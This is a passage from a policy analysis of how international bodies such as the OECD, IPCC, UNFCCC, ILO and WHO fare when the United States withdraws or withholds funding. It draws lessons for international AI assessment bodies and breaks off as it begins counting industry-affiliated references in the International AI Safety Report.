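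The United States also joined a G7 statement on AI in June 2025 that was mainly about prosperity and helping smaller companies adopt the technology. By February 2026, according to Digital Watch, the OECD was updating its Hiroshima reporting framework to suit small and medium-sized companies. That may be sensible, but it also moves some effort away from the few developers whose models pose the most serious risks and towards a subject no member objects to.

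### Has the AI work changed since 2024?

The titles of the OECD's AI publications don't show risk becoming less prominent after January 2025, as it should have if American pressure had changed the work. Publications in 2023 and 2024 included *Advancing Accountability in AI*, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* and the futures group's assessment of risks and benefits. In 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, the capability indicators and *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?*, a study of the first Hiroshima reports. In early 2026 it published a report on AI agents, the due diligence guidance and scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration.

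The subjects of the OECD's AI work have shifted a little, from what might go wrong to how to measure and report it. One would expect this anyway as a programme matures, since an organization defines an incident before it designs the form for reporting one. Reports also take a year or more to produce, so much of what came out in 2025 was part of plans that members had approved while Biden was president.

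The change is clearer in how the OECD talks about its work. In the transcript of the Delhi speech that Digital Watch published, Cormann used the word "adoption" nine times and "safety" once, in a promise of policies that are "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety". He began with productivity and investment and discussed risks later. He did not mention human rights, democracy, disinformation, bias or the environment, all of which appear in the Principles or in the OECD's earlier work on them.

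One speech of under eight minutes is weak evidence. India had built the summit around AI's practical benefits, and an economic organization would naturally talk about productivity. Cormann also reported that the number of incidents was rising and warned that 27 percent of employment is in the occupations most at risk of automation. However, he said that American firms attract 75 percent of the world's venture capital for AI and did not call this a problem, whereas the UN panel treated a similar American lead in computing power as a political danger.

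There is no good evidence that the United States has made the OECD drop a safety project. But if officials in a closed committee ranked a proposal too low to be funded, outsiders couldn't see it happen.

### Useful to everyone, or careful with the largest member?

One flattering explanation for the OECD's survival is that every member benefits from it. Baird, president of the US Council for International Business, argued before Trump's return that OECD standards hold other countries to the same rules as American companies, and that the OECD's members are a powerful voice against unfair practices by China. The council represents American business at the OECD, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is good. American companies use OECD rules to avoid paying tax twice on the same profits. In AI, answering one questionnaire that many governments recognize is cheaper for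 a company than answering a different one for each country.

The OECD's work on other issues gives governments a reason to stay. A president who left over the minimum tax would also lose a say in export credits, investment rules, steel subsidies and much else. A government that withdraws from the Report or the UN panel loses only its part in an assessment of AI.

The less flattering explanation is that the OECD lasts because it retreats when a large member objects. In 2001, the George W. Bush administration withdrew its support from an OECD campaign against tax havens, and within months the OECD narrowed the campaign mostly to the exchange of information between tax authorities. The campaign survived and eventually achieved much in that area, but it gave up part of its original aim. The exemption for American multinationals in 2026 followed the same pattern.

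The International Energy Agency, an autonomous body within the OECD framework, is a closer parallel to scientific assessment. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, threatened to withdraw the United States unless the agency changed how it worked. He had complained that its forecasts favoured green energy. That November the agency's annual outlook brought back a scenario it had dropped about five years earlier, in which demand for oil and gas keeps growing until 2050. Many analysts think the scenario is useful, so the agency may have had good reasons to restore it, but readers can no longer be sure that those reasons were only scientific.

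On AI, the second explanation doesn't fit the timing very well. Biden was president when the OECD made its reporting framework voluntary and left the answers unverified. It did so because governments and companies would not have agreed to more, and Japan and several European governments were probably as cautious as the Americans. The OECD's AI work was mild from the start, so the Trump administration has had little to attack.

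The United States has probably stayed in the OECD because the organization is useful, and the AI work has given it no reason to leave because members habitually seek agreement. Neither guarantees US funding. The OECD is a fairly safe place for a ministry to put shared definitions, incident data or a common reporting form, since one hostile member would struggle to remove them. It is a much less promising home for a report that might conclude that the largest member's companies are taking unacceptable risks. Such a report would have to get past that member's officials in committee, or appear under the name of a Secretary-General whose job depends partly on their government's consent.

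## The UN climate panel after the United States withdrew

The United States has so far stayed in the OECD, but in January 2026 Trump ordered it to withdraw from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC is the closest precedent for an AI assessment body, since it reviews published research for governments without recommending policies. American scientists have contributed more to its reports than scientists from any other country. Almost two years after the American government stopped taking part, hundreds of authors are still drafting the next assessment. The most serious problem now is that the remaining governments can't agree on when to publish it.

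### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), it has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Member governments meet in plenary and decide by consensus. They settle the outline, budget and timetable of each assessment and elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work.

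Three working groups write the main reports. The first covers the physical science of climate change, the second covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and the third covers ways of cutting emissions. Each has a technical support unit, a small office that organizes the authors and the reviews. Individual governments pay for these offices.

The IPCC appointed 664 volunteer authors for its current assessment, the seventh, more than half of them from developing countries, according to the draft minutes of its October 2025 session (IPCC, 2026). Experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments alone review a third. The plenary then approves each summary for policymakers line by line, but governments don't negotiate the wording of the much longer chapters it summarizes.

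The IPCC's authors are unpaid and host governments cover many other costs, so its central trust fund needs less than 10 million Swiss francs a year (a franc is worth somewhat more than a US dollar). All contributions are voluntary. Most of the money pays for delegates and scientists from poorer countries to attend meetings.

### What the United States stopped doing

The American government first stayed away from the panel's plenary in February 2025, when it met in Hangzhou, China. Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, did not travel. NASA also ended its contract for the American staff who supported that group.

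Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026 made the US absence from the IPCC official. It lists the IPCC among 35 non-UN bodies, although two UN agencies founded the panel and the WMO hosts its secretariat in Geneva. The UN bodies on the list include the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty behind the yearly climate summits, and the United Nations University, which lends staff to the UN's AI panel. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding as far as the law allows.

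The United States had little to withdraw from, because the IPCC has no treaty of its own and charges no membership fee. Any member of the UN or the WMO may take part, and the WMO is not on Trump's list of organizations to leave. Leaving the climate convention requires a year's notice, but a later president could return to the IPCC by sending a delegation to its next meeting and would owe no arrears. In March 2026, Earth Negotiations Bulletin still reported that the IPCC had 195 members.

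By leaving, the American government also lost its influence over the text of the panel's summaries. During Trump's first term, its diplomats sat in the plenary and could object to any sentence, which they can no longer do. A hostile member can therefore be more of a problem for a body that works by consensus if it stays than if it leaves.

### Who replaced the Americans

Governments normally nominate most of the IPCC's authors, but organizations with observer status can too. In 2025, a group of American universities with that status formed an alliance to put names forward, and the American Geophysical Union, a learned society, ran the applications. The alliance worked fairly well. About 50 of the authors and reviewers are from the United States, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*.

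The universities can use this route only if member governments, meeting in plenary, admit them as observers by consensus. In March 2026 the governments admitted 20 new observers, including the California Institute of Technology. Four older applications remained pending, and Saudi Arabia wanted the panel to dismiss them.

Other governments helped replace the lost technical staff. In a budget paper, the IPCC (2025) added about 905,000 francs for a support unit in Malaysia, using money that Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden had earmarked for it. Some of the money was left over from contributions that the United States had earmarked in 2023 and 2024, under Biden. The unit gave the working group staff whom NASA could not dismiss, though it was not created only to replace lost staff, since the group's other co-chair is Malaysian.

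Ko Barrett, the WMO's deputy head, is running the IPCC's secretariat as interim secretary (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Barrett is American but works for an international organization, so the withdrawal order does not apply to the post.

### The trust fund

The panel had more trouble replacing money than people. According to a fundraising paper by the IPCC (2026), its trust fund spent more than it received in 2024, and the gap grew in 2025, when the fund spent 6.9 million francs and received 3.8 million. The fund's cash fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million francs that year.

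In June 2026 the IPCC's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told climate negotiators in Bonn that only 19 percent of that year's approved budget had arrived, according to the Pacific news service PINA. Many governments pay late in the year, so the shortfall was less serious than the figure suggests. If the approved budget was close to the 8.8 million francs that the IPCC expected to spend, 19 percent would be about 1.7 million, compared with about 1.2 million received in the first half of 2025.

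How long the reserve lasts depends as much on spending as on income, because an assessment costs the most in its last years. The IPCC planned to spend 8.8 million francs in 2026, 9.8 million in 2027, 7.6 million in 2028 and 6.7 million in 2029. The table combines the IPCC's own projections with two simple calculations. One repeats the 2025 deficit every year, and the other assumes the fund receives only 1.7 million francs a year.

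| Yearly income (francs) | Yearly spending | Effect on the reserve of 14.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million, as in 2025 | 6.9 million, as in 2025 | Runs out in late 2030 |
| 3.8 million | As planned | Runs out by the end of 2028 |
| 1.7 million | As planned | Runs out around the end of 2027 |
| 3.8 million | Significant cuts | 3.7 million left at the end of 2029 |
| 3.8 million | Severe cuts | 12.5 million left at the end of 2029 |

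The third row is too pessimistic because it counts no payments in the second half of any year. The second row best shows what happens if governments change nothing. In the second half of 2027, the fund would fall below the 5 million francs that the IPCC wants to keep for an orderly closure, and it would run out before the cycle ends in 2029. Jim Skea, the British energy researcher who chairs the IPCC, told Inside Climate News in the spring that there should be enough money to finish, and said, "I don't have existential angst about it at the moment". There will be enough only if governments pay more than they did in 2025 or the IPCC makes cuts.

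Severe cuts would keep the IPCC solvent but would hurt some countries much more than others. All meetings would move online from 2027, as they did during the pandemic, and the IPCC would stop editing, translating and printing the assessment's reports. Authors could still write the reports, but delegates from small countries with poor internet connections and ministries that work in French or Arabic would find it harder to take part. The panel would probably lose legitimacy with developing countries well before it became unable to publish.

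The loss of American funding only partly explains the shortfall. Inside Climate News also blamed support from other countries, which is uneven, as the IPCC's table of contributions shows. The European Union's contribution fell from 3.1 million francs in 2023 to about 40,000 in 2024, though the 2023 payment may have covered several years. China gave about 18,000 francs in 2024 and nothing in 2022 or 2023, although it also pays for a technical support unit.

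Friendly governments responded faster when the first Trump administration moved to cut off funding for the IPCC. In 2017 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised that Europe would make up the difference. France paid 5.5 million francs in 2018 and Denmark 1.5 million. Governments have not provided help on that scale since 2025, though the amount needed is small. The IPCC calculated that contributions of 5.8 million francs a year, 2 million more than in 2025, would let it finish the assessment as planned and keep its closing reserve.

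The two UN agencies that founded the IPCC give it some protection by paying for its two most senior secretariat posts. But this support is shrinking, because from 2026 one of the agencies, the WMO, charges the IPCC's trust fund 300,000 francs a year for some administrative services it used to provide for free.

### Foundations and the climate secretariat

Private donors have given little to the IPCC. Its list of contributions for the first half of 2025 includes only one private donor, the Trottier Family Foundation of Canada, which gave money for the IPCC's data archive. Foundations have given far more to the UNFCCC's secretariat in Bonn, which organizes the climate negotiations and helps governments report their emissions.

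That secretariat has a core budget, which treaty members pay by formula, and a supplementary fund for projects, which relies on gifts. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists the gifts it received in the first eight months of 2026:

| Donor | Millions of US dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Philanthropies | 12.1 | 33% |
| Wellcome Trust | 6.2 | 17% |
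| Sequoia Climate Foundation and ClimateWorks Foundation | 0.5 | 1% |
| Germany | 6.7 | 18% |
| Australia | 3.1 | 8% |
| All other governments and public bodies | 8.5 | 23% |
| Total | 37.0 | 100% |

Four foundations supplied half of the new money, and the largest gave almost twice as much as the most generous government. The United States gave nothing. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of Bloomberg Philanthropies, had promised in January 2025 that private American donors would cover what their government owed the secretariat.

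This is the best evidence that philanthropy can quickly replace a large state's funding, but it also shows the drawbacks. Bloomberg and Wellcome, a British health research foundation, together gave 49 percent of the total, so the secretariat now depends on two boards of trustees instead of a few governments. Bloomberg has run for president as a Democrat, which makes it easier for Republicans to call the secretariat partisan.

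Project donations are also a poor fit for an organization with permanent duties. In the *Programme budget for the biennium 2026–2027*, the UNFCCC secretariat responded to a finding by the UN's auditors that its growing dependence on supplementary money causes operational problems. The core budget still depends on governments, and at the end of March 2026 the secretariat had 57.4 percent of the €40.8 million it needed for the year (UNFCCC, 2026). That is not alarming so early in the year, but a foundation's grant for a health project does not fill the gap.

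An assessment body might find private money easier to use because its budget is so small. Bloomberg's gift alone would have covered more than a year of the IPCC's spending. Trust is the harder problem, because readers might doubt a climate assessment that a campaigning billionaire paid for, or an AI assessment that an AI investor paid for.

### Three years of argument over ten months

Governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when the three working groups should publish their reports. IISD's *IPCC 63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan* describes one side as wanting the reports in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", a review every five years of progress under the Paris Agreement. The other side wants more time for governments to review the drafts.

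The meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 opened with three options in a paper from Skea. Delegates expanded the list to seven, then cut it to four. Bomzan sets out those four for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to the slower side.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
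| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The fastest and slowest timelines proposed for the last report differ by only ten months. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports in 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). The United States is in neither camp because it no longer takes part.

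The arguments for a slower schedule have some merit. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so the faster options leave them about three years. India argued that scientists from developing countries need enough time to take part properly, and Saudi Arabia argued that small delegations can't review several long drafts at once. Under every option, at least two of the three reports would also miss the technical part of the stocktake, which ends in June 2028.

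But a report published in September could still inform the stocktake's political conclusions, which come at a summit late in 2028. If governments wait until 2029, the report will miss that summit, and the next stocktake won't come until 2033. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, warns that countries could plan their next steps without an agreed view on matters such as how far some of the warming can be reversed. Several of the governments asking for delay are large producers of oil, gas or coal, and would probably welcome a stocktake with less science in it. Kenya also asked for delay but is not a large producer, so the demand for more time can't be only a tactic.

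The argument then spread to the budget. In March Saudi Arabia had warned that postponing the timetable might leave the panel without an approved budget. That happened in October, when Skea suspended the meeting with neither a timetable nor a budget for the rest of the cycle. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) described a "serious funding crisis". The panel still had money, but from January it would have had no agreed budget for spending it.

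Drafting continued, and in October Elin Lerum Boasson, a Norwegian author, said the teams on all 15 chapters of the report on cutting emissions had finished first drafts (Øvrebø, *Økt usikkerhet*, 2026). But Bart van den Hurk, a co-chair of the group on impacts, said the lack of a budget left scientists unsure how to proceed. In November, authors published an open letter about funding and the timetable (Inside Climate News, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, 2026).

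Governments resumed the meeting online and agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December. They again postponed talks on the timetable, this time to a session in Singapore in March. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief had also heard that the decision defers important milestones beyond Singapore.

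Consensus allows any government to block a decision, not only the reluctant ones. In March 2026, Germany blocked even the minutes of the panel's three previous sessions because they didn't record which country had said what.

### What governments' approval costs and what it buys

When the plenary approves a summary, the authors present it one sentence at a time, and any delegation can object. Delegates may ask to reword or delete a sentence, but the authors must confirm that the remaining text is consistent with the underlying chapters. The resulting summary is cautious and sometimes incomplete. In 2014, governments reviewing the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the material stayed in the full report.

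In return, the summary carries an authority that independent experts can't give it. Ministers can easily disown the International AI Safety Report, but a minister who disowns an IPCC summary has to explain why the country's own delegates accepted its wording. Negotiators can then argue about what to do rather than whether the planet is warming.

Approval doesn't bind governments completely. In October 2018 the plenary approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait accepted the text, but two months later, at the climate summit in Poland, they refused to let the conference "welcome" the report because they did not want to be seen endorsing it.

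The IPCC is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations puts its cycle at six to seven years, compared with three for its biodiversity counterpart. Line-by-line approval accounts for only a small part of this, since it takes a week or two per summary. Writing and reviewing take most of the time, and the worst delays in this cycle have come from the plenary's power over the timetable and budget. Governments could keep the power to approve summaries without controlling the timetable or budget. A founding document could fix the publication date in advance and still let governments approve a short summary. The General Assembly did the first of these for AI when it required an annual report.

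### How far the comparison carries to AI

The IPCC's experience is encouraging because it suggests that scientists can keep taking part after their government withdraws. A government can stop paying its officials to attend, but it has trouble keeping professors out when universities can nominate them and other countries will pay for the staff. This should hold for AI too, as it did for the 2026 edition of the Report.

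After losing a major donor, the IPCC could not rely on its supporters to provide another 2 million francs a year. An AI body that depends on donations from a few governments should expect the same problem, even if all of them approve of its work. A timetable dispute like the IPCC's is less of a danger to the UN's AI panel, which has no government plenary that could delay it.

The comparison is weakest on the effects of delay. Climate science is mature, and the IPCC has completed six assessments since 1990. The last, finished in 2023, still describes the climate well enough for most decisions. If the next is ten months late, it will miss a deadline, but governments will lose little knowledge. At the pace the UN's AI panel reported for some software tasks, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double about one and a half to two and a half times in ten months. An AI assessment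 delayed that long might describe systems that nobody uses any more.

Climate researchers can also work from public records of temperature, ice and sea level, which many countries have kept for decades. A group in Norway can check a result from California using the same data. Outsiders can't check an AI company's results on its own models this way without the company's permission. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so losing that country's goodwill could matter more for AI safety science than for climate science.

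The IPCC also had advantages that no AI body yet has. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, and scientists are willing to do years of unpaid work for it, partly because authorship helps their careers. It entered 2025 with enough cash to cover more than two and a half years of spending at that year's rate, which gave it time to look for new donors. Without similar reserves, a comparable loss of income would affect the UN's AI panel within months.

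## How other international organizations fare when a large member stops paying

When the American money stopped, the IPCC had savings, and its authors were volunteers. An organization that has to pay hundreds of salaries every month would find it much harder to absorb such a loss. Political scientists have counted how many international organizations shut down, become inactive or lose members, and their figures give a rough idea of how likely these outcomes are.

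### How often international organizations die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39 percent) no longer existed by 2015. The study covers only bodies that states founded directly and that had at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets.

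These deaths include 61 organizations replaced by successors and 40 that merged with or were absorbed by other bodies, so some of the work probably continued in almost half the cases. Members dissolved another 58, and 48 count as dead because they showed no activity for more than ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired, though few organizations have an expiry date.

The organizations that died had lasted 23 years on average. Of all 561 organizations, 47 (about one in twelve) died within ten years of their founding, and about a fifth died within twenty. The true twenty-year rate is slightly higher because the newest organizations had not yet existed that long. The risk of dying falls after about three decades and levels off at around fifty years.

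Technical and scientific bodies survive better than most. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates imply that in any given year they are about 40 percent less likely to die than economic organizations. Security organizations are nearly four times as likely as technical ones to die without a successor. The International Telecommunication Union has survived since 1865 by doing useful work with few geopolitical consequences. An AI assessment body that reviews published research resembles these technical bodies, but it would look more like a security body if governments came to treat AI mainly as a matter of national power.

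Global bodies and those with many members also tend to last longer, although this may be partly because successful organizations attract members. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a follow-up by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Size helps organizations survive too. *The Death of Major International Organizations*, a 2022 study by Dijkstra and Debre, found only 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815.

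These odds apply to the OECD, which is large and more than sixty years old, but they are probably too favourable for the two younger AI bodies. The UN panel would not qualify for the 2018 study, because an existing organization created it. Earlier research cited by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that such offshoots died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. The International AI Safety Report would not qualify either, since it has no treaty, member states or budget of its own. But a very small body costs little to keep. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that small budgets may let some organizations survive "under the radar", but does not test this.

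### Organizations that meet and achieve little

An organization can also keep its office open for years without doing much. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organization of North African states, held no full meeting between 1994 and 2012. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni would count it as alive today. Gray (2018) argues in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* that such bodies need their own category.

Gray studied 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. Gray counted an organization as dead if a standard yearbook didn't list it or described it as inactive. For the rest, Gray compared trade among the members with what a statistical model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language. If the members traded less than predicted, Gray classed the organization as a "zombie". About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were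 dead.

The trade test is rough, because members may trade little for reasons the organization can't control. It also has no obvious equivalent for a scientific assessment, where one would have to check whether each edition contained anything new. But the proportions are still a useful warning, because an organization in this group was almost four times as likely to be a zombie as to be dead.

Gray's explanation is that organizations do better when they can attract capable people and those people have enough autonomy to carry out the mandate. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous. As crime and poverty worsened, CARICOM struggled to fill its senior posts. A cash crisis can have a similar effect, since good staff have other options and usually leave before an organization closes.

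The experts who write AI assessments can find other work especially easily. The Report had a secretariat of 14 for its last edition and the UN panel has 21 staff, so losing three or four experienced people would noticeably affect either one.

### When members leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from formal, treaty-based organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen. Governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave later rejoin.

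But a member that leaves can take a long time to return. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in 1983 and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave a third time on 31 December 2026. An agency that looks after world heritage sites can survive a twenty-year absence, but an AI assessment would go through many editions in that time, and the returning government would have missed all the decisions those editions were meant to inform.

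In an earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. They used a narrower definition of death, counting organizations that merged or had a successor as survivors. About a quarter (136) died by that definition. A withdrawal by an ordinary member made no measurable difference to the risk, and neither did several withdrawals at once.

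Who left mattered more. After a founding member announced its departure, an organization's risk of shutting down was about five times as high, though the estimate ranges from roughly 1.4 to 20 times. Some founders may have left because the organization was already failing. For example, the United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982, when demand for tin was falling, and the council shut down in 1990.

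Departures by economically powerful members had the opposite association. Only five of the 51 organizations that lost such a member died. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also count 12 organizations that the United States withdrew from between 1919 and 2011, none of which died. They evidently leave out the tin council, where American membership lapsed because the United States did not sign a new treaty. They suggest that the remaining members may unite or make overdue reforms once a difficult partner has left.

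That explanation is plausible, but the statistical result is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect is so large that it implies zero risk. Models like this produce such estimates when no organization in the group happened to die in the year after a departure was announced. Powerful states may also belong to sturdier organizations to begin with. It is safer to conclude that losing a rich member is rarely fatal than that it helps. The two findings have opposite implications for the OECD, since the United States is both its richest member and one of its founders.

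The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, and those reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. UNIDO still exists, but Britain left in 2012 and eight more countries, including France and Denmark, followed over the next five years.

These studies record only announced departures, so they do not count a government that stops paying but remains a member, as is the case at the International Labour Organization.

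### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, sets international standards on matters such as working hours, injuries and forced labour. The United States owes 22 percent of the ILO's regular budget. In October 2025, BusinessWorld's *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025) described an internal document that put several members' combined debt at more than 260 million Swiss francs, about a third of two years' dues. A month later the ILO's head, Gilbert Houngbo, called the crisis "unprecedented in recent decades", according to The Jakarta Post's *ILO wracked by unprecedented crisis* (2025).

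The United States is the ILO's main debtor, but not the only one. It owed more than 173 million francs, and China and Germany were also behind, according to *ILO Financial Crisis Workers Rights Under Threat* (2026), an article by the global union federation IndustriALL. By 29 May 2026 the American debt had reached 257 million francs, or $328 million, according to The Star's *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* (2026). That is roughly three years of dues. The oldest part dates from 2024, when Biden was president, so the debt began as the usual late American payment and became more serious.

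The ILO froze hiring and non-essential travel, and considered moving dozens of staff out of Geneva to cheaper places. A staff member told Reuters in the spring that if members didn't pay by September, the organization would be 27 million francs short and might cut 120 posts by January. The Thai news site Prachatai reported in *ประเทศสมาชิก ILO ค้างชำระ 368 ล้านฟรังก์* (2026) that by July the ILO was preparing to make those cuts, and that members owed a total of 368 million francs.

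Programmes that relied on voluntary contributions had ended sooner. In March 2025 the US Labor Department cancelled its grants for fighting child labour and forced labour abroad, including some for projects run by the ILO. Unlike unpaid dues, which remain a debt that a later government may settle, a cancelled grant leaves nothing to collect. The difference may not matter much to the staff concerned, because the ILO can't pay salaries with dues it hasn't received.

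By custom, the ILO's largest contributor fills one of its deputy director posts, and the ILO also told Washington that it would not appoint the American candidate unless the United States paid. Diplomats told Reuters that the ILO was asking for at least $50 million, which is less than a sixth of the debt but more than the expected shortage of 27 million francs. A large debtor can therefore keep an organization running by paying a small part of what it owes, at a time it chooses. The UN's AI panel has no comparable post to withhold.

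### Abandon it, leave it or decide

In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration’s Abandonment of the ILO Harms Workers* that the United States was abandoning the ILO and that workers in America and abroad would bear the consequences. It put the US debt to the organization at roughly $300 million. Ten American trade associations also urged the administration to resume its support, according to *US trade associations urge Trump to restore ILO funding* (Singsit, 2026), an article in a clothing industry publication.

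The case for leaving outright is that the United States gets little for its money, because it already has strong labour laws and has ratified only 14 ILO conventions. Schaefer (2026), in *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO*, accepts both points and calls the organization "useful to the U.S., but not vital". Though a conservative critic of the UN, Schaefer sees real benefits. Countries that would resist American labour standards in a trade agreement will often accept international ones, which make it harder for foreign competitors to undercut American companies by treating workers badly.

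Schaefer mainly criticizes the United States for its indecision over the ILO. Trump's review of international organizations missed its August 2025 deadline, and the eventual list of 66 bodies to leave did not include the ILO. The United States has neither left nor paid, and Schaefer argues that it has lost influence as a result.

The indecision also hurts the ILO, arguably more than a withdrawal would. When a member leaves, the others can adopt a smaller budget and divide the costs again. While it stays, the budget still includes its 22 percent share, and nobody knows whether to cut posts permanently or wait for the money.

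The United States has left the ILO before, in 1977 under President Jimmy Carter, after giving notice in 1975. Schaefer credits Ronald Reagan with the return, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date it to 1980, when Carter was still president. So a country can apparently leave an organization and rejoin it under the same president.

### The weapons inspectors

A case from October 2026 gives the ILO's supporters less reason to hope that the administration will pay once it sees the benefits. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes limits on American funding for two leading agencies that work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, although the State Department had identified both as directly advancing American national security, economic interests and global stability.

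The description best fits the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verify the destruction of chemical arsenals. The United States normally pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and a little over a fifth of the OPCW's. The administration had also requested money for the IAEA in its 2027 budget.

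This body serves American interests about as well as any international body could. Its inspectors can enter sites in countries where American officials would never be welcome, and other governments trust their findings more than they would trust American intelligence. If Washington limits funding even for this body, then an organization's usefulness to a member does not guarantee that the member will pay.

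One reason is that the diplomats who judge an organization useful do not fully control its funding. Congress has to approve the money and the administration has to release it, which it did not always do in 2025. A limit is milder than a withdrawal, and officials may lift it later. But the case weakens the common argument that governments will keep paying for AI assessments because they need the information. A minister needs a review of published AI research less urgently than a count of another country's enriched uranium, and can get a rougher version of the review from advisers at home.

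### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had to manage without the United States since January 2026, when the American withdrawal took effect. Its members had a year to prepare. In May 2025 they approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 percent less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. They also raised their own assessed contributions by 20 percent, or about $90 million a year, and governments and foundations pledged at least $210 million more. The new money comes to about $390 million over two years, less than a third of the roughly $1.3 billion that the United States gave in 2022 and 2023. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see one possible benefit, since the remaining countries agreed on a pandemic treaty that they might not have reached with the United States involved. They also expect the WHO's knowledge and programmes to shrink.

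### Existing, publishing on time and publishing what it finds

All of these organizations have survived so far, but survival can mean three different things for a body whose job is to inform governments. The weakest is that the body still exists. Most of the statistics measure this, so they would count the Arab Maghreb Union as surviving even though it went 18 years without a full meeting.

A body that is short of money may also keep publishing on schedule. In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record, which helps to separate a temporary slowdown from real decline. By that standard, the ILO is doing better than its finances suggest. Its annual report on how countries apply labour standards came out in early 2026, during the cash crisis. The IPCC is in better financial shape for now, but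 its members still can't agree on a date for its next assessment.

The most demanding test is whether the body publishes its findings even when a large contributor will dislike them. The ILO passed a version of this test in the same report, in which it told China, one of the members behind on their dues, to "immediately cease any discriminatory practices" against Uyghurs and cited evidence of coercive labour programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. Schaefer attributes this frankness to the votes that employers and unions have in the ILO alongside governments, because they care more about labour policy than about diplomatic manners. Criticizing the United States while asking it for $50 million would be a harder test.

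No dataset covers this kind of survival, and an organization may be tempted to sacrifice it to protect the other two kinds. Members often try to win back a country that has left, and they can reasonably offer it better management. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2003 after UNESCO cut its budget and changed its hiring. An assessment body can offer the same things, but it could also soften its conclusions to win the country back, which would be easy and might go unnoticed. The International Energy Agency's revived oil and gas scenario is hard to judge for this reason.

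Outsiders are more likely to notice if they can see how a text changed. The IPCC publishes its drafts and the reviewers' comments after each report is finished, so a patient reader can find out which sentences were cut and who objected to them.

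## Where the assessments get their evidence

The International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the OECD do not test the most advanced models, and they cannot compel companies to disclose anything. The report and the panel review what others publish. The OECD relies mainly on press reports, experts' ratings and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire. A body with secure funding and friendly members could therefore still lack evidence. Readers can use published drafts to find out whether a sentence was cut, but not whether a company withheld a test result.

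The three also borrow from one another. Bengio and colleagues used OECD research to build the 2026 Report's scenarios of future AI progress, and Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Agreement between two of these bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they may be working from the same studies.

### How much of the Report's evidence comes from industry

The 2026 edition puts an asterisk beside each "industry-affiliated" reference, meaning one that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of authors from such a company. The asterisks make a rough count of these references easy to repeat. The table below counts each reference number once per passage, including those in captions, boxes, tables and footnotes.

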